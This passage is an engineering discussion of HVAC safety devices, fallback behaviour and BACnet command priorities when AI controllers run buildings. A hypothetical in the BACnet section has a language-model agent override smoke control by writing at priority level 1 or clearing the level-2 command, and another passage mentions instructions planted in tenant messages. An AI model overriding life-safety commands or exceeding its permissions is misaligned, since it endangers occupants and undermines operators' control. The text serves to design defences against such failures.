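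A low-water cut-out stops the burner before the boiler runs partly dry and its metal overheats. Atlas Copco's *Boiler safety equipment basics* divides these devices into floats and probes. A float sinks with the water and opens a switch. A probe passes a small current through the water, and the current stops when the level falls below its tip. Sediment can hold a float up, which leaves the burner running in an empty boiler. Scale on a probe usually blocks the current, so the burner shuts down even though the boiler is full. For steam boilers, the US standard CSD-1 requires two cut-outs, each on its own pipe, according to Burnham Commercial's *CSD-1 Controls and Safety Devices for Automatically Fired Boilers* (2015). With separate pipes, one plug of sediment can't disable both.

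Flame supervision closes the gas valve if the flame goes out. On an older boiler, a small pilot flame heats a thermocouple, a joint of two metals that generates a few hundredths of a volt. That voltage holds the valve open, so the valve shuts when the pilot goes out and the joint cools. Newer burners detect the flame by the current it conducts or the ultraviolet light it emits. California allows gas burners of 400,000 Btu an hour (117 kW) or less up to 90 seconds to shut off the fuel, and larger ones up to 10 seconds. In 90 seconds, a 117 kW burner releases about 0.27 m³ of unburnt natural gas, enough to make more than 5 m³ of air flammable.

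A worn-out thermocouple fails safely by letting the valve close, but an ultraviolet sensor can fail by signalling a flame that is no longer there. The newer detectors also feed an electronic burner control that often contains a small program, so flame supervision sometimes depends on software. That program is fixed at the factory and separate from the building automation system.

If all of these fail, the boiler still has a relief valve, which uses no electricity. Pressure lifts a disc against a spring, and water or steam escapes through a pipe. California requires the relief valves to keep a hot-water boiler's pressure from rising more than 10% above its permitted maximum, even with the burner at full output. It also forbids a shut-off valve in the discharge pipe. The relief valve on a hot-water tank usually responds to temperature as well, and opens at about 99 °C. Scale can seal either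 kind of valve shut, and people sometimes plug one that drips. A relief valve can stop the vessel from bursting, but it doesn't turn off the burner.

The mixing valve that prevents scalding is also mechanical. A wax capsule in the mixed water expands as the water warms, pushing a piston that narrows the hot inlet and widens the cold one. With a 60 °C tank and 10 °C mains water, the mix must be 64% hot water to reach 42 °C at the tap. If an AI controller raises the tank to 75 °C, the piston reduces the hot share to 49% and the tap stays at 42 °C. But if limescale has jammed the piston at the 64% setting, the tap delivers water at about 52 °C, which can scald within a few minutes. The valve also doesn't protect against the opposite mistake, a tank cool enough for *Legionella* to grow.

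### Devices on the air handler

The example building's air handler has frost protection only in software. Many air handlers also have a freezestat, a low-temperature switch with a gas-filled tube several metres long that the installer runs back and forth across the coil. The coldest short stretch of tube determines the pressure inside, so even one small patch of freezing air can trip the switch and stop the fan. In most designs a leak in the tube also trips the switch, because the pressure falls as it would in the cold. A freezestat fails to protect the coil if the tube misses the cold spot, or if cold air keeps arriving after the fan stops.

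A duct smoke detector draws some of the passing air through a perforated tube into a chamber, where smoke scatters light onto a sensor. A relay in the detector opens the fan's control circuit to stop the fan. With this wiring, an agent can't keep the fan running by putting a software interlock into service mode. The detector works poorly when the fan is off, because little air reaches the chamber, so the rooms still need their own smoke alarms. Dust can cause false alarms, and a clogged tube can prevent the detector from tripping. Installers can also wire the relay to the wrong point. Many fans have an electronic speed drive with a manual mode, and if the relay interrupts only the automatic start signal, a fan in manual mode will keep running during a fire.

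### Refrigerant leaks

Many new heat pumps use R-32 or R-454B, mildly flammable refrigerants classed as A2L. R-32 can burn only above its lower flammability limit, about 0.31 kg per cubic metre of air. Suppose 2 kg leaks into a bedroom with a floor area of 12 m² and a 2.5-metre ceiling. Spread evenly through the room, it reaches about 0.07 kg/m³, or 22% of the limit. If it all settles in the lowest half metre, it reaches 0.33 kg/m³, which can burn. Running the heat pump's indoor fan mixes the air and prevents this layer from forming.

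UL 60335-2-40 requires the refrigerant detection system to respond at 25% of the flammability limit, according to UL Solutions' *Updated Requirements for Refrigerant Detection Systems*. UL Solutions' *Inspecting Refrigerant Detection Systems in HVAC Equipment* (2024) describes the usual response as running the indoor fan, opening any dampers that divide the ducts into zones, stopping the compressor and turning off possible ignition sources such as electric heaters. Some systems keep the compressor running briefly to pump refrigerant out of the indoor section. The detector must signal for these actions within 15 seconds and keep signaling for at least five minutes. Smaller systems may have no detector, because the requirement generally starts at a refrigerant charge of about 4 pounds (1.8 kg).

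ASHRAE (2022), the American society of heating and cooling engineers, added further requirements in its own refrigeration standard. Nobody may adjust the trip point or recalibrate the detector on site, which blocks two ways an AI controller can defeat a safeguard. The fan must also start if the detector fails its self-check. A draft change to the residential version, ASHRAE's *Proposed Addendum i to Standard 15.2-2024* (2026), would relax one detail by requiring zone dampers only to start opening within 15 seconds.

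Manufacturers wire the leak response to override the thermostat. In a conventional system, the thermostat receives 24 volts on a wire labelled R and sends that voltage back along other wires to call for heating or cooling. According to Daikin's *Accessory / Zoning Kit for R-32 Systems* (2025), the detection system disables the R wire and runs the blower at full speed during a leak. An AI controller can still set the thermostat to 30 °C, but the thermostat has no voltage to send as a call for heat.

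The manufacturer Johnson Controls connects the thermostat to the leak-detection board instead of directly to the unit's main board. "That way, the safety controller has control of the unit," the company's vice president Chris Forth told Turpin (2024), in *OEM Unveils Refrigerant Detection Systems*. *Refrigerant leak sensor and mitigation device and methods*, a patent document, describes a version with a single relay, whose coil has power in normal use. When the sensor detects a leak, it cuts that power, which disconnects the temperature controller and connects the blower.

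Disabling the R wire may not stop a smart thermostat that has a battery or its own power supply from calling for heat. Daikin therefore tells installers to disconnect the R wire and see whether the thermostat switches off. If it stays on, they change its setpoint to call for cooling and then for heating, and the thermostat fails the test if either starts. Installers must not fit the R-32 equipment with a thermostat that fails.

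A leak detector does contain software, but it can still act independently of an AI controller that cannot alter its firmware (the program built into it) or cut the heat pump's power. Engineered Systems' *How Refrigerant Leak Detection Technology is Advancing* describes the sensor and its firmware as part of a protective electronic circuit that has to pass its own tests. The detector's independence is easy to check when the controller connects through thermostat wires. UL Solutions notes that some systems use a manufacturer's own digital link instead, and an owner should then ask what else can send messages over it. The current international edition of the equipment standard, IEC's *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2026), calls for appliances to run under remote control without creating a hazard. The same test is right for AI control, because the heat pump cannot distinguish a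 careful remote command from a careless one.

A failed detector also stops the heating. Trane's *Refrigerant Leak Sensor System* describes units that carry out the full leak response, including turning off the compressor and electric heater, if the sensor is faulty, disconnected or at the end of its life. This protects against fire, but in January it leaves the top-floor flats without heat until someone replaces the sensor.

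### The frozen coil

Miles Ryan is a commissioning engineer, who checks that building systems work as designed. His firm was asked for an opinion in a dispute between a building's owner and the contractor who had replaced the building's controls. The old control system had stopped working, and nobody could recover its program or settings. The contractor agreed to install new local controllers, keep the sensors and wiring that still worked, and write new programs from the original drawings. In the first cold snap, an air handler's cooling coil froze and burst, causing nearly $20,000 of damage.

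The air handler had a supply fan that sent air to the rooms, and a separate intake fan that pushed outdoor air in through a damper. Three interlocks connected them:

1. The intake fan could run only if a switch proved that the damper was open. This interlock was hardwired.
2. The damper could open only if the supply fan was running. This interlock existed only in software.
3. The supply fan could run only if the freezestat had not tripped. This interlock was hardwired.

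Together, the interlocks should have stopped the cold air. A tripped freezestat stops the supply fan, the program then closes the damper, and the closed damper stops the intake fan. But the contractor had never programmed the second interlock, which closes the damper when the supply fan stops. When the freezestat tripped, the supply fan stopped as intended, but the new program kept the damper open because the schedule showed the building as occupied. With the damper open, the intake fan could still run, and it blew freezing air onto the coil until the coil burst.

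Both hardwired interlocks worked as designed. The contractor had assumed that the second one was hardwired too, or that the freezestat would at least cut power to the intake fan. The drawings showed otherwise, but only someone who compared the written sequence with the wiring diagram could have noticed the missing wire. Ryan concluded that the missing program was the root cause. The repair added the program and new hardwired interlocks between the two fans.

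An AI controller that replaces an old control program could repeat this mistake without anyone misreading a drawing. Suppose engineers train one on a year of records from the old system, logged every five minutes. If the freezestat tripped once that year for half an hour, only six of the 105,120 entries show what the damper should do during a trip. If the winter was mild and the freezestat never tripped, none do. The AI controller could match the old program almost perfectly on ordinary days and still lack the interlock.

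It is safer to leave the old local program in place and let the AI controller send it setpoints, as in the example building. If the old program has to be removed, someone should first list every interlock and record whether wiring or software carries it out. They should then trip each safeguard on purpose and watch all the connected equipment, not just the part that is supposed to stop. In Ryan's case, checking only the supply fan would have missed the fault, but checking the damper and the intake fan as well would have revealed it before winter.

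### The limits of hardwiring

Ryan considers hardwired interlocks more reliable and easier to troubleshoot than a few lines of program in a controller that the building already has, but generally more expensive. That is the relevant comparison in most buildings. *When less is more* (Processing Magazine, 2025) reports savings of up to 85% from hardware-based safety systems, but it compares them with programmable safety controllers in refineries.

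Relays also have weaknesses. Vermeulen, a sales executive at Schneider Electric, recalls that in the hardwired plants of the 1980s one faulty relay could disable a whole safety function, hidden faults were hard to detect, and every change meant rewiring. His employer sells programmable safety systems, but he is right about hidden faults, since a welded relay contact looks the same from outside as a healthy one. Lundteigen notes in *Hardware and software logic* that industrial systems usually combine hardwired devices with programs. For a building, it makes sense to pay extra to hardwire the few interlocks that protect life and leave the rest in software.

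Hardwired logic is also limited to on and off. A switch can stop the basement extractor fan whenever the burner is running, but it can't easily allow the fan a higher speed when the burner is on low. And a series circuit can only take power away, so it can't keep a flat warm. An installer can partly fill that gap by connecting a simple second thermostat in parallel with the one that the AI controller adjusts, so that either can call for heat:

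heating = (AI-controlled thermostat or low-temperature thermostat) × safeguards

A second thermostat set to 18 °C will call for heat even if the AI controller has chosen 12 °C. It should take its power from the same R wire as the controller, so that a refrigerant leak still disables both. This works only on a heat pump that accepts conventional thermostat wiring, and it can't help if the heat pump has broken down.

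Nuisance trips tempt people to bypass the device. On a boiler, they usually do this with a jumper, a short wire across the safety switch's terminals. In its guide, the National Board accepts jumpers for testing and maintenance, but warns that people may also use them to keep a boiler running when a control has failed. The building automation system may have no record of a jumper, so the boiler can run for years without its cut-out. *Safety Control Operation* recommends setting manual-reset limits well above the operating temperature to avoid needless shutdowns. An AI controller that raises the operating temperature to just below the limit removes that margin.

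A protective device can look faulty when it is working correctly. *A2L Dissipation Fan Operation* (2025), a service bulletin, describes heat pumps whose indoor fans seem to start at random. The leak sensor needs at least 15 minutes of continuous airflow to calibrate itself, so the board's software can run the fan even when nothing is calling for heating or cooling. A resident may take this for a defect, and an energy-saving agent may report it as waste. If either of them gets the board disconnected, the heat pump loses its leak protection.

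A controller that runs equipment close to its limits also wears out the safeguards. Intertek's *Standards Update Notice (SUN)* (2023) lists the operating cycles that the third edition of UL 60335-2-40 sets for various parts:

| Part | Operating cycles |
|---|---|
| Contactor for a compressor or other motor | 100,000 |
| Thermal cut-out, self-resetting | 100,000 |
| Thermal cut-out, reset by hand | 6,000 |
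| Electrical pressure limiter, self-resetting | 3,000 |
| Electrical pressure limiter, reset by hand | 300 |

If an AI controller runs a heat pump at its pressure limit because that is most profitable, and trips a self-resetting limiter ten times a day, the limiter reaches the 3,000 cycles required in testing after 300 days. Switching the compressor on for five minutes and off for five adds 144 cycles a day to its contactor, which reaches its test requirement of 100,000 in just under two years. Many parts will last longer than these tests require. But after 3,000 cycles the test gives no assurance that the limiter will open, and the system still relies on it ten times a day.

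## What equipment does when power or the controller fails

If the example building lost power on that cold morning, every program in it would stop at once. The state of each damper, valve and fan would then depend on springs and relays that an engineer chose years earlier.

### Springs and relays

A small electric motor opens the air handler's outdoor-air damper, winding up a spring as it turns, and then holds the damper open against the spring. When the power stops, the spring closes the damper, often within 15 seconds. An engineer who wants the damper to open instead mounts the motor the other way round. Cheaper motors have no spring, so the damper stays where it was when the power stopped.

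A relay also contains a spring, which moves its contacts when the coil loses power. This can switch a machine on or off, provided the machine has its own power supply.

The table gives common fail positions. Designers can choose others, and each choice leaves some hazard uncovered.

| Equipment | After losing power | Hazard it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boiler gas valve | Spring closes it | Unburnt gas, carbon monoxide, overheating | Cold rooms, frozen pipes |
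| Outdoor-air damper | Spring closes it | Frozen coil | No fresh air |
| Hot-water valve on an air handler's heating coil | Spring opens it | Frozen coil | Overheated duct |
| Valve that heats the hot-water tank | Spring closes it | Scalding | *Legionella* in a cooling tank |
| Smoke damper in a duct | Spring closes it | Spreading smoke | No ventilation |
| Air handler fan | Contactor releases, fan stops | Spreading smoke | Build-up of leaked refrigerant |
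| Leak-response relay in a heat pump | Disconnects the thermostat, connects the blower | Flammable refrigerant | Cold rooms, and no airflow if the whole building loses power |
| Fan that pressurises a staircase | Backup supply runs it | Smoke in the escape route | Failure of the backup supply |

A damper or valve motor can lose its control signal while it still has power. Many of these motors set their position from a signal between 0 and 10 volts. If the signal wire breaks, the motor reads 0 volts, the same as if the controller had sent a 0-volt command. The installer therefore has to make sure that 0 volts also gives the safe position. A crashed program can be worse, because the controller may keep sending its last voltage and the spring never acts. Many local controllers guard against this with a watchdog, a separate timer that the program has to reset every second or so. If the resets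 stop, the watchdog restarts the controller or cuts its outputs.

Controllers also need a safe default for missing sensor readings. Trane's *UC400 keeps going into freeze avoidance mode* describes a local controller that assumes 0 °F (−18 °C) outdoors when it has no valid outdoor temperature. That is below its 35 °F threshold, so it starts protecting the coil from frost. The assumption is cautious, but it causes nuisance trips in warm weather. As one remedy, Trane suggests entering a false outdoor temperature above the threshold. If nobody removes that value before winter, the controller will treat a freezing night as mild. An AI agent that looks up the fault will find the same advice.

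### When safe states conflict

Protecting a coil from frost takes several actions at once. For an air handler without a return fan, HPAC Engineering's *Freezestat Control Methods Protect Coils* recommends stopping the supply fan, closing the outdoor-air damper, opening the water valve and keeping the pumps running. In a power cut, the fan stops and springs can move the damper and the valve, but the pumps also stop, and still water freezes sooner than moving water. The US National Institutes of Health bulletin *Heating and Cooling Coil Freeze Protection Design for 100% Outside Air AHUs* (2023) requires a spare circulation pump on water-filled preheat coils in air handlers that use only outside air. It also describes pressure-relief caps on the ends of the coil, which protect it from bursting and need no power.

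The open valve can be a hazard when the fan is off, because no moving air carries the heat away. A Honeywell control manual warns that steam or very hot water may then melt the linkages of nearby fire dampers. In the manual's design, the valve holds the air leaving the coil at 38 °C if the fan stops in freezing weather, and closes if the fan stops in mild weather. A spring can't do this because it has only one resting position, so a safe state that depends on the weather needs power, a sensor and a working controller.

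Fans have the most conflicting safety requirements. They should usually stop when there is smoke and run when refrigerant leaks. Exhaust fans should run when carbon monoxide builds up in a car park, but in a boiler room an extractor fan could draw in more flue gas, so the burner should stop and outdoor air should come in. Some taller buildings have a fan that blows outdoor air into the escape stairs during a fire, so that air leaks outwards around the doors and keeps smoke out. Stopping every fan in an emergency would let smoke into those stairs.

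With heating the conflict is slower, because the harm from turning it off, to pipes and to people, takes hours to develop.

Designers settle such conflicts in advance with a cause-and-effect table, which lists detectors down one side and equipment along the top. They decide which detector takes priority when two call for opposite actions. If an air handler has both a duct smoke detector and a refrigerant coil, a reasonable order of priority for its fan would be the fire service's manual switch, smoke, a refrigerant leak, frost, and then comfort. Smoke ranks above the leak because it is already harming people, while the refrigerant still has to reach a flammable concentration and meet a flame. If the duct served only one room, an engineer might rank the leak above smoke, since the fan could not spread the smoke to other rooms.

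The ranking also depends on how long people can wait. Ten minutes without heat rarely hurts anyone, so a leak response can safely override a call for heat for that long. A leak response that keeps the heating off all night needs a second measure, such as a portable heater or a call to someone who can move the resident.

A technician can test a fixed ranking completely before anyone moves in, because five detectors, each either on or off, have only 2⁵ = 32 combinations. A capable AI controller could in principle do better, since it might have information about which room the smoke came from and who was at home, and might handle a combination of events that the designer overlooked. But a language model may give different answers to the same input, so one successful test guarantees little. It may also be slow. Neubauer and colleagues report delays of seconds to minutes for agents that diagnose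 HVAC faults in several steps, which they consider acceptable for offline checks but not for real-time monitoring. A fire may also cut the agent's network connection.

CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies, advise in joint guidance that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in systems that control physical equipment. They wrote it for critical infrastructure such as power and water, but the reasons apply equally to a block of flats. A language model would be more useful at the design stage, where it could search the cause-and-effect table for missing combinations and an engineer could decide what to do about them.

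### When the AI controller stops

An AI controller can fail while the rest of the building has power, for example if its computer crashes or its internet connection drops. In the Indiana house where Mulayim and colleagues tested a learned controller for a month, faults in outside services or the measurement system interrupted it five times, for about seven days in total. The heat pump could run without the learned controller because its own controls followed whatever setpoint the thermostat held.

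When the AI controller fails, the danger is that its last command stays in effect. BACnet, which ranks competing commands, normally keeps a command in force until some program withdraws it. Suppose the AI controller puts the top-floor flats into unoccupied mode at noon and crashes at one o'clock. If its command outranks the building's own schedule, the flats stay in that mode all night, even though the schedule calls for heat at five.

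A user of VOLTTRON, an open-source platform for controlling buildings, described a similar fault in an online post, *volttron actuator agent rpc revert not working*. The user's program set some HVAC controls to unoccupied, then tried to withdraw the command. The program logged a success, but a scan of the equipment still showed the commanded value, with higher priority than the building's own schedule. This is one person's report and the cause is unclear, but someone checking only the program's log would have missed the problem.

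A heartbeat is a regular signal that the sender is still running. VOLTTRON's *Actuator Agent* documentation describes a heartbeat from the program that passes commands to equipment. The program switches a value between 1 and 0, every 60 seconds by default. The value has to change because a crashed program could leave a constant 1 behind. According to the documentation, a device that detects that the heartbeat has stopped should "ideally" override VOLTTRON's commands and resume normal operation, but someone has to program the device to do this. Because the heartbeat comes from the program that delivers commands, it can continue after the AI controller that chooses them has crashed.

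Time-limited commands let equipment recover when the AI controller stops sending commands. For example, the AI controller sets the temperature to 19 °C for the next 15 minutes, and the local controller starts a countdown. If no new command arrives before the countdown ends, the local controller returns to its own setpoint. The countdown has to run in the local controller because the AI controller can't cancel its command after a crash. In VOLTTRON, programs can reserve a device for a fixed period, but restoring the device's earlier values requires a separate request.

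*ThermoLLM* (2026) describes a simulation in which a language model plans heating and cooling setpoints for five zones over the next 75 minutes. The software applies only the first 15 minutes of each plan before requesting another. If the request fails or the reply is invalid, the software uses setpoints from fixed rules without retrying. This fallback protects against model failure, but it runs in the same software that calls the model, so a real building would also need a countdown in the local controller in case that software crashed.

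A countdown that cancels commands unless they are renewed can't stop an AI controller that is working normally and renews a bad command every 15 minutes. To stop bad commands like this, the building needs fixed software that checks the commands.

The local controller also needs a complete control sequence to fall back on, with its own schedule and setpoints, stored where the AI controller can't edit it and able to run without the internet. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend that every process that uses AI have a way back to conventional automation or manual control, and that operators use it when the AI's output falls below set standards, before the AI fails completely. They also warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to run equipment by hand. A caretaker could keep those skills, and find faults in the fallback sequence, by switching the AI controller off for a day each autumn.

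### A controlled handback

An abrupt return to the fixed sequence can send a sudden draft of cold air into the offices. Suppose the AI controller had set the air handler's supply air to 24 °C and the fixed sequence calls for 16 °C. If the setpoint changes instantly, the heating valve closes and the supply air cools quickly. The local controller can prevent this by starting at 24 °C and lowering the setpoint by half a degree a minute, which takes 16 minutes.

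When the control loop takes over a valve, it should also start from the valve's present position. Many loops add up past errors to decide how far to open a valve. If a loop keeps adding while another program controls the valve, it may drive the valve fully open or shut as soon as it takes over.

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes eight safety mechanisms, including smooth transfer, for the AI that controlled cooling in Google's data centres. If the AI broke a safety constraint, the system switched automatically to a neutral state. It also kept ordinary rules as a backup, and operators could leave AI control at any time.

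If an internet outage affects 200 flats, all their heat pumps could start together and overload the electrical supply. Delaying each heat pump's start by a random time of up to ten minutes spreads the load. The AI controller should also wait until its connection has stayed up for, say, an hour before it takes over again, or a poor connection will keep switching the flats between two sets of rules. Safeguards should skip these delays, so that a fan that has to stop for smoke stops at once.

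### How quickly a house cools

The time available for fallback depends on how fast the building loses heat. Take an invented house with a thermal resistance, R, of 5 kelvins per kilowatt, which means that each kilowatt of heating keeps it 5 °C warmer than the air outside. Its heat capacity, C, is 2 kilowatt-hours per kelvin, the heat needed to warm the whole house by one degree. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues give the simplest model of such a building. With the heating off and no heat from the sun or the occupants, it becomes:

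C × dT/dt = (T(outside) − T) / R

The solution is a curve that falls quickly at first and then more slowly:

T(t) = T(outside) + (T(start) − T(outside)) × e^(−t/RC)

The time constant is RC, here 5 × 2 = 10 hours. If the heating stops when the house is at 20 °C and the air outside is at −10 °C, the difference is 30 degrees. The house cools to 5 °C, which halves the difference to 15 degrees, in 10 × ln 2, or about 6.9 hours. Pipes in an outside wall may be much colder than the rooms, so some could freeze before then.

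People are at risk much sooner, because the house falls below the WHO's recommended minimum of 18 °C after 41 minutes and below 16 °C after 1.4 hours. Holding 20 °C in this weather takes 6 kilowatts, so a heating system that can deliver 8 kilowatts would need 7.3 hours after the repair to warm the house from 5 °C back to 18 °C. If the heating failed at 11 p.m. and was repaired at 6 a.m., the house would not be back at 18 °C until about 1:15 p.m.

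A 15-minute time limit on commands suits this house. If the last command before a crash turned the heating off, the temperature would fall by only 0.7 °C before the local controller took over. With a one-hour limit, it would fall by 2.9 °C, to about 17 °C. A local controller that took over after three missed heartbeats would react in about three minutes. But a house already at 18 °C has no margin, so the AI controller's permitted range matters as well as the time limit. Mulayim and colleagues prohibited setpoints below 17 °C, which also limited how low a setpoint could remain in force after their controller failed.

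Real time constants are uncertain. Mulayim and colleagues fitted the Indiana house's resistance and heat capacity in two ways. Multiplying resistance by heat capacity gives a time constant of about 13 hours from one fit and 5 hours from the other. Both figures are rough because the models also included heat stored deeper in the structure. A designer choosing a time limit should use the lower figure.

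A fallback that takes minutes is fast enough to protect against cold, but far too slow for refrigerant leaks or smoke. A refrigerant detector has to signal within 15 seconds, so its response can't wait for the AI controller's command to expire.

### The Nest failure of January 2016

In January 2016 a software fault drained the batteries of Nest thermostats, which learn a household's routine to set the heating. NDTV's *Nest Thermostat Glitch Leaves Users in the Cold*, a reprint of a New York Times article, describes the failure in the writer's home. He had set the thermostat to 70 °F (21 °C) overnight, but at four in the morning it was off and the baby's room was at 64 °F (18 °C). In the example house, a fall like that would take a little over an hour when it is −10 °C outside.

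Nest's co-founder Matt Rogers blamed the thermostat shutdowns on a December software update whose fault took about two weeks to appear. 9to5Google's *Nest software bug shuts down smart thermostats for many customers* (2016) traced the fault to version 5.1.3 or later and reported that it affected all three generations of the thermostat. Google's *Learn about Nest thermostat software update history* dates that version to 17 November 2015 and the next to 10 December, and notes that some updates take weeks to reach every device. A trial in a few homes would have caught the fault only if the trial had lasted more than two weeks.

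According to the BBC's *Nest thermostat bug leaves users cold*, Nest did not say how many homes went cold, and some users reported that their homes had heated up unexpectedly instead. Higginbotham (2016), in *Nest, the Poster Child for the Smart Home, Is Having Relationship Issues*, called those affected a "select few", while 9to5Google wrote of many customers.

Nest said it had fixed the problem for 99.5% of customers. The rest might need a nine-step restart that included taking the thermostat off the wall and charging it by USB cable, first for 15 minutes and later for at least an hour. Nest offered to send an electrician to anyone who couldn't manage it. Google lists further updates on 11 and 21 January. The second improved thermostats that had become slow or unresponsive.

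A thermostat with a flat battery can't call for heat, so the boiler or furnace stays off. That is safe as far as fire and carbon monoxide are concerned, but dangerous for a baby in January. Returning to a fixed schedule would not have helped, because the schedule was stored in the same device and relied on the same battery. Google's list also includes a February 2012 fix for a battery fault that affected some Nest thermostats after a service outage, so an outage had already caused problems in the thermostats themselves.

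Kent Goldman, a Nest customer in San Francisco, had a similar failure in November 2015. After more than an hour on hold with Nest's technical support, he bought a mechanical thermostat for about $25 at a hardware store. A thermostat like that, connected in parallel with a Nest and set to 18 °C, could have kept the heating running after the Nest's battery died.

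## Which commands win and who may send them

When two thermostats are wired in parallel, the heating runs if either one calls for heat. Commands to the air handler's fan are harder to reconcile because a schedule, an AI controller, a caretaker and a smoke-control program can all send them over the same network, sometimes within the same minute. BACnet, the protocol that carries these commands, resolves conflicts by giving control to the highest-priority command.

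### The sixteen levels

An output that programs can command, such as the fan's on-off point, has a list of 16 slots called a priority array. Each command carries a command priority from 1 (highest) to 16, and the local controller stores the command in the slot with that number. An unused slot holds the value Null, and the output follows the highest-ranked slot that is not Null, according to the basic rule quoted in an ASHRAE (2025) ruling on the current standard. A program releases its command by writing Null to the same slot, not 0, which would command a valve to shut.

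A command that arrives without a number goes into slot 16. If all the slots are empty, the output takes a stored default value, as Beckhoff's *Command prioritization*, an equipment manufacturer's guide, explains. Six of the levels have a set use:

| Level | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Manual life safety | A firefighter stops the fan from the fire panel |
| 2 | Automatic life safety | A smoke-control program stops the fan |
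| 5 | Critical equipment control | Frost protection stops the fan |
| 6 | Minimum on/off | A timer keeps a compressor from restarting too soon |
| 8 | Manual operator | The caretaker stops the fan from the workstation |
| 16 | Default | A program sends a command without a number |

Designers can assign the other levels freely. Beckhoff's *Priority controller* assigns level 7 to hand operation at the equipment cabinet and level 15 to the ordinary control program. An AI controller could then use level 12, where its commands would override the ordinary program but not the caretaker or the safeguards.

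Level 6 also limits wear. Designers might set a compressor's minimum on and off times to ten minutes each. The local controller then fills slot 6 after each start or stop, so an AI controller at level 12 can start the compressor at most three times an hour, or 72 times a day. At that rate, the contactor would take nearly four years to reach its test requirement, twice as long as if the compressor ran for five minutes and then stopped for five.

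On the cold morning in the example building, a fire in an office might produce this sequence:

| Time | Message | Slot 2 | Slot 12 | Slot 15 | Fan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6:30 | Ordinary program writes "on" at 15 | Null | Null | on | on |
| 6:35 | AI controller writes "on" at 12 | Null | on | on | on |
| 6:50 | Smoke control writes "off" at 2 | off | on | on | off |
| 6:55 | AI controller writes "on" at 12 again | off | on | on | off |
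| 7:20 | Smoke control writes Null at 2 | Null | on | on | on |

The message at 6:55 succeeds even though the fan stays off, because the local controller has stored the command. An AI controller that checks only for a success message will wrongly treat the fan as running, so it should read the fan's actual state. At 7:20 the fan starts as soon as smoke control releases its command, although nobody has decided that starting it is safe. Designers can prevent this by having smoke control hold its "off" command until someone resets it at the fire panel.

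Many settings have no priority array, so a new command overwrites the old value, according to Siemens' *Command Priorities and Priority Arrays*. A flat's heating setpoint may be one of these settings. If the AI controller changes it from 19 °C to 12 °C and later writes Null to hand control back, the standard requires the local controller to ignore the Null but report success. In a 2025 ruling, ASHRAE agreed that this rule should cover only values that have a priority array in some devices and not in others, which still includes many setpoints. The AI controller can therefore log a successful handback while the setpoint stays at 12 °C. Designers can avoid this by choosing a local controller whose setpoint has a priority array, or one that restores its own setpoint when a time-limited command lapses.

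### A rank is not a permission

In the fire described above, the smoke control command won only because the AI controller used priority level 12. The sender chooses this number, and basic BACnet cannot check whether the sender was entitled to use it.

Suppose a language-model agent has instructions to keep the offices ventilated and notices that its commands at level 12 have no effect. It could write "on" at level 1, which would start the fan. It could also delete the smoke-control command by writing Null at level 2, because one program can clear a slot that another filled. If smoke control sends its command only once, the fan will then run.

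Priority levels have therefore worked as an agreement between people. In *Quiver* (2016), an experiment on a university building's HVAC system, the facilities staff gave the researchers one fixed level for their commands and kept the highest levels for emergencies such as fire. This was sensible, but it depended on the researchers' software using the assigned level.

Software can also end up at the wrong level by default. Some gateways translate between BACnet and OPC UA, a protocol common in factories. OPC Foundation's *B.5 Write with priority* recommends that these gateways write at level 8 unless someone configures another level. An AI controller connected through a gateway with this default would write at the same level as the caretaker. If the caretaker had switched off the basement extractor fan because it was pulling flue gas into the room, the AI controller's next "on" command would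 replace the caretaker's "off".

*Enhancing Attack Detection Capabilities in BACnet/IP Networks Using Machine-Learning Models* (2026) reports that most BACnet networks still lack encryption and proper authentication, so any device on them can read values, change them and issue commands. Operator software gives some protection. Siemens' version, for example, lets people command only the levels their user privileges allow. But an agent that sends messages straight to the local controllers bypasses that software. *BACnet MCP Server*, which anyone can download from PyPI, lets language-model agents read sensors and operate equipment through BACnet devices.

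### What Secure Connect adds and leaves out

In January 2024, a cyberattack on a heating company in Lviv, Ukraine, left more than 600 apartment buildings without heat for nearly two days in sub-zero weather.

BACnet Secure Connect, a newer way of carrying BACnet messages, is meant to keep outsiders off a building's network by encrypting messages and admitting only devices that hold a trusted digital certificate. But ASHRAE (2024) wrote in an addendum to the standard that the admitted devices "all have equal authority". An AI controller needs a certificate for its ordinary work, and that certificate would also let it write at level 1 to any fan on the network.

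The addendum deals with this by adding authentication, which proves which device sent a message, and authorisation, which decides what that device may do. The current edition of the standard, published in December 2024, includes both (ASHRAE, 2024). The owner writes a policy that names the sender, the devices it may command and its permissions. The policy can also set start and end times. A local controller can store the policy, or a central authorisation server can sign it and issue it as a token, which the AI controller sends with its commands. Either way, the local controller refuses any protected action that the policy doesn't cover.

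The standard defines nine permissions. The last column below is a suggested policy for an AI controller, not part of the standard.

| Permission | What it allows | Give it to an AI controller? |
|---|---|---|
| View | Read private data | Yes, where the task needs it |
| Adjust | Change setpoints | Yes, on chosen equipment |
| Control | Command equipment in normal running | Only where setpoints are not enough |
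| Override | Take points out of service, command at high priorities | No |
| Config | Configure and program devices | No |
| Bind | Set which other devices a device reads from or writes to | No |
| Install | Add inputs and outputs, upload different programs | No |
| Auth | Change permissions | No |
| Infrastructure | Announce the network's layout and the time | No |

The bind permission is dangerous because a device uses its own credentials when it follows a link. An AI controller with this permission could create a link that gets a more trusted device to send a command the controller may not send itself.

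Authorisation also limits what a hijacker can do. In ASHRAE's example, a compromised controller for one room's airflow could still send false readings to its air handler, but it couldn't command other equipment as if it were the operator's workstation. Similarly, someone who plants instructions in a tenant's message gains only the permissions of the AI controller that reads it. This limit holds only if the AI controller has its own identity, because BACnet identifies devices, not the programs running on them. If the AI controller sends its commands through the workstation's connection, local controllers can't distinguish them from the workstation's own.

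Authorisation was added in protocol revision 29, according to ASHRAE's *Addendum 135-2020cp Now Published* (2024). A buyer can ask for that revision but, because support for authorisation is optional, should also ask whether the product checks permissions. A policy can't single out one point or limit a value, so an AI controller with permission to adjust the local controller in a flat can normally adjust every setpoint there to any value the device accepts. Manufacturers can define narrower permissions of their own, but an owner can't count on a product having them.

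Older devices outside Secure Connect can keep a list of approved senders. Such a list will stop an AI controller that addresses the wrong boiler by mistake, but not one that gives the workstation's device number as its own, which is possible on an insecure network.

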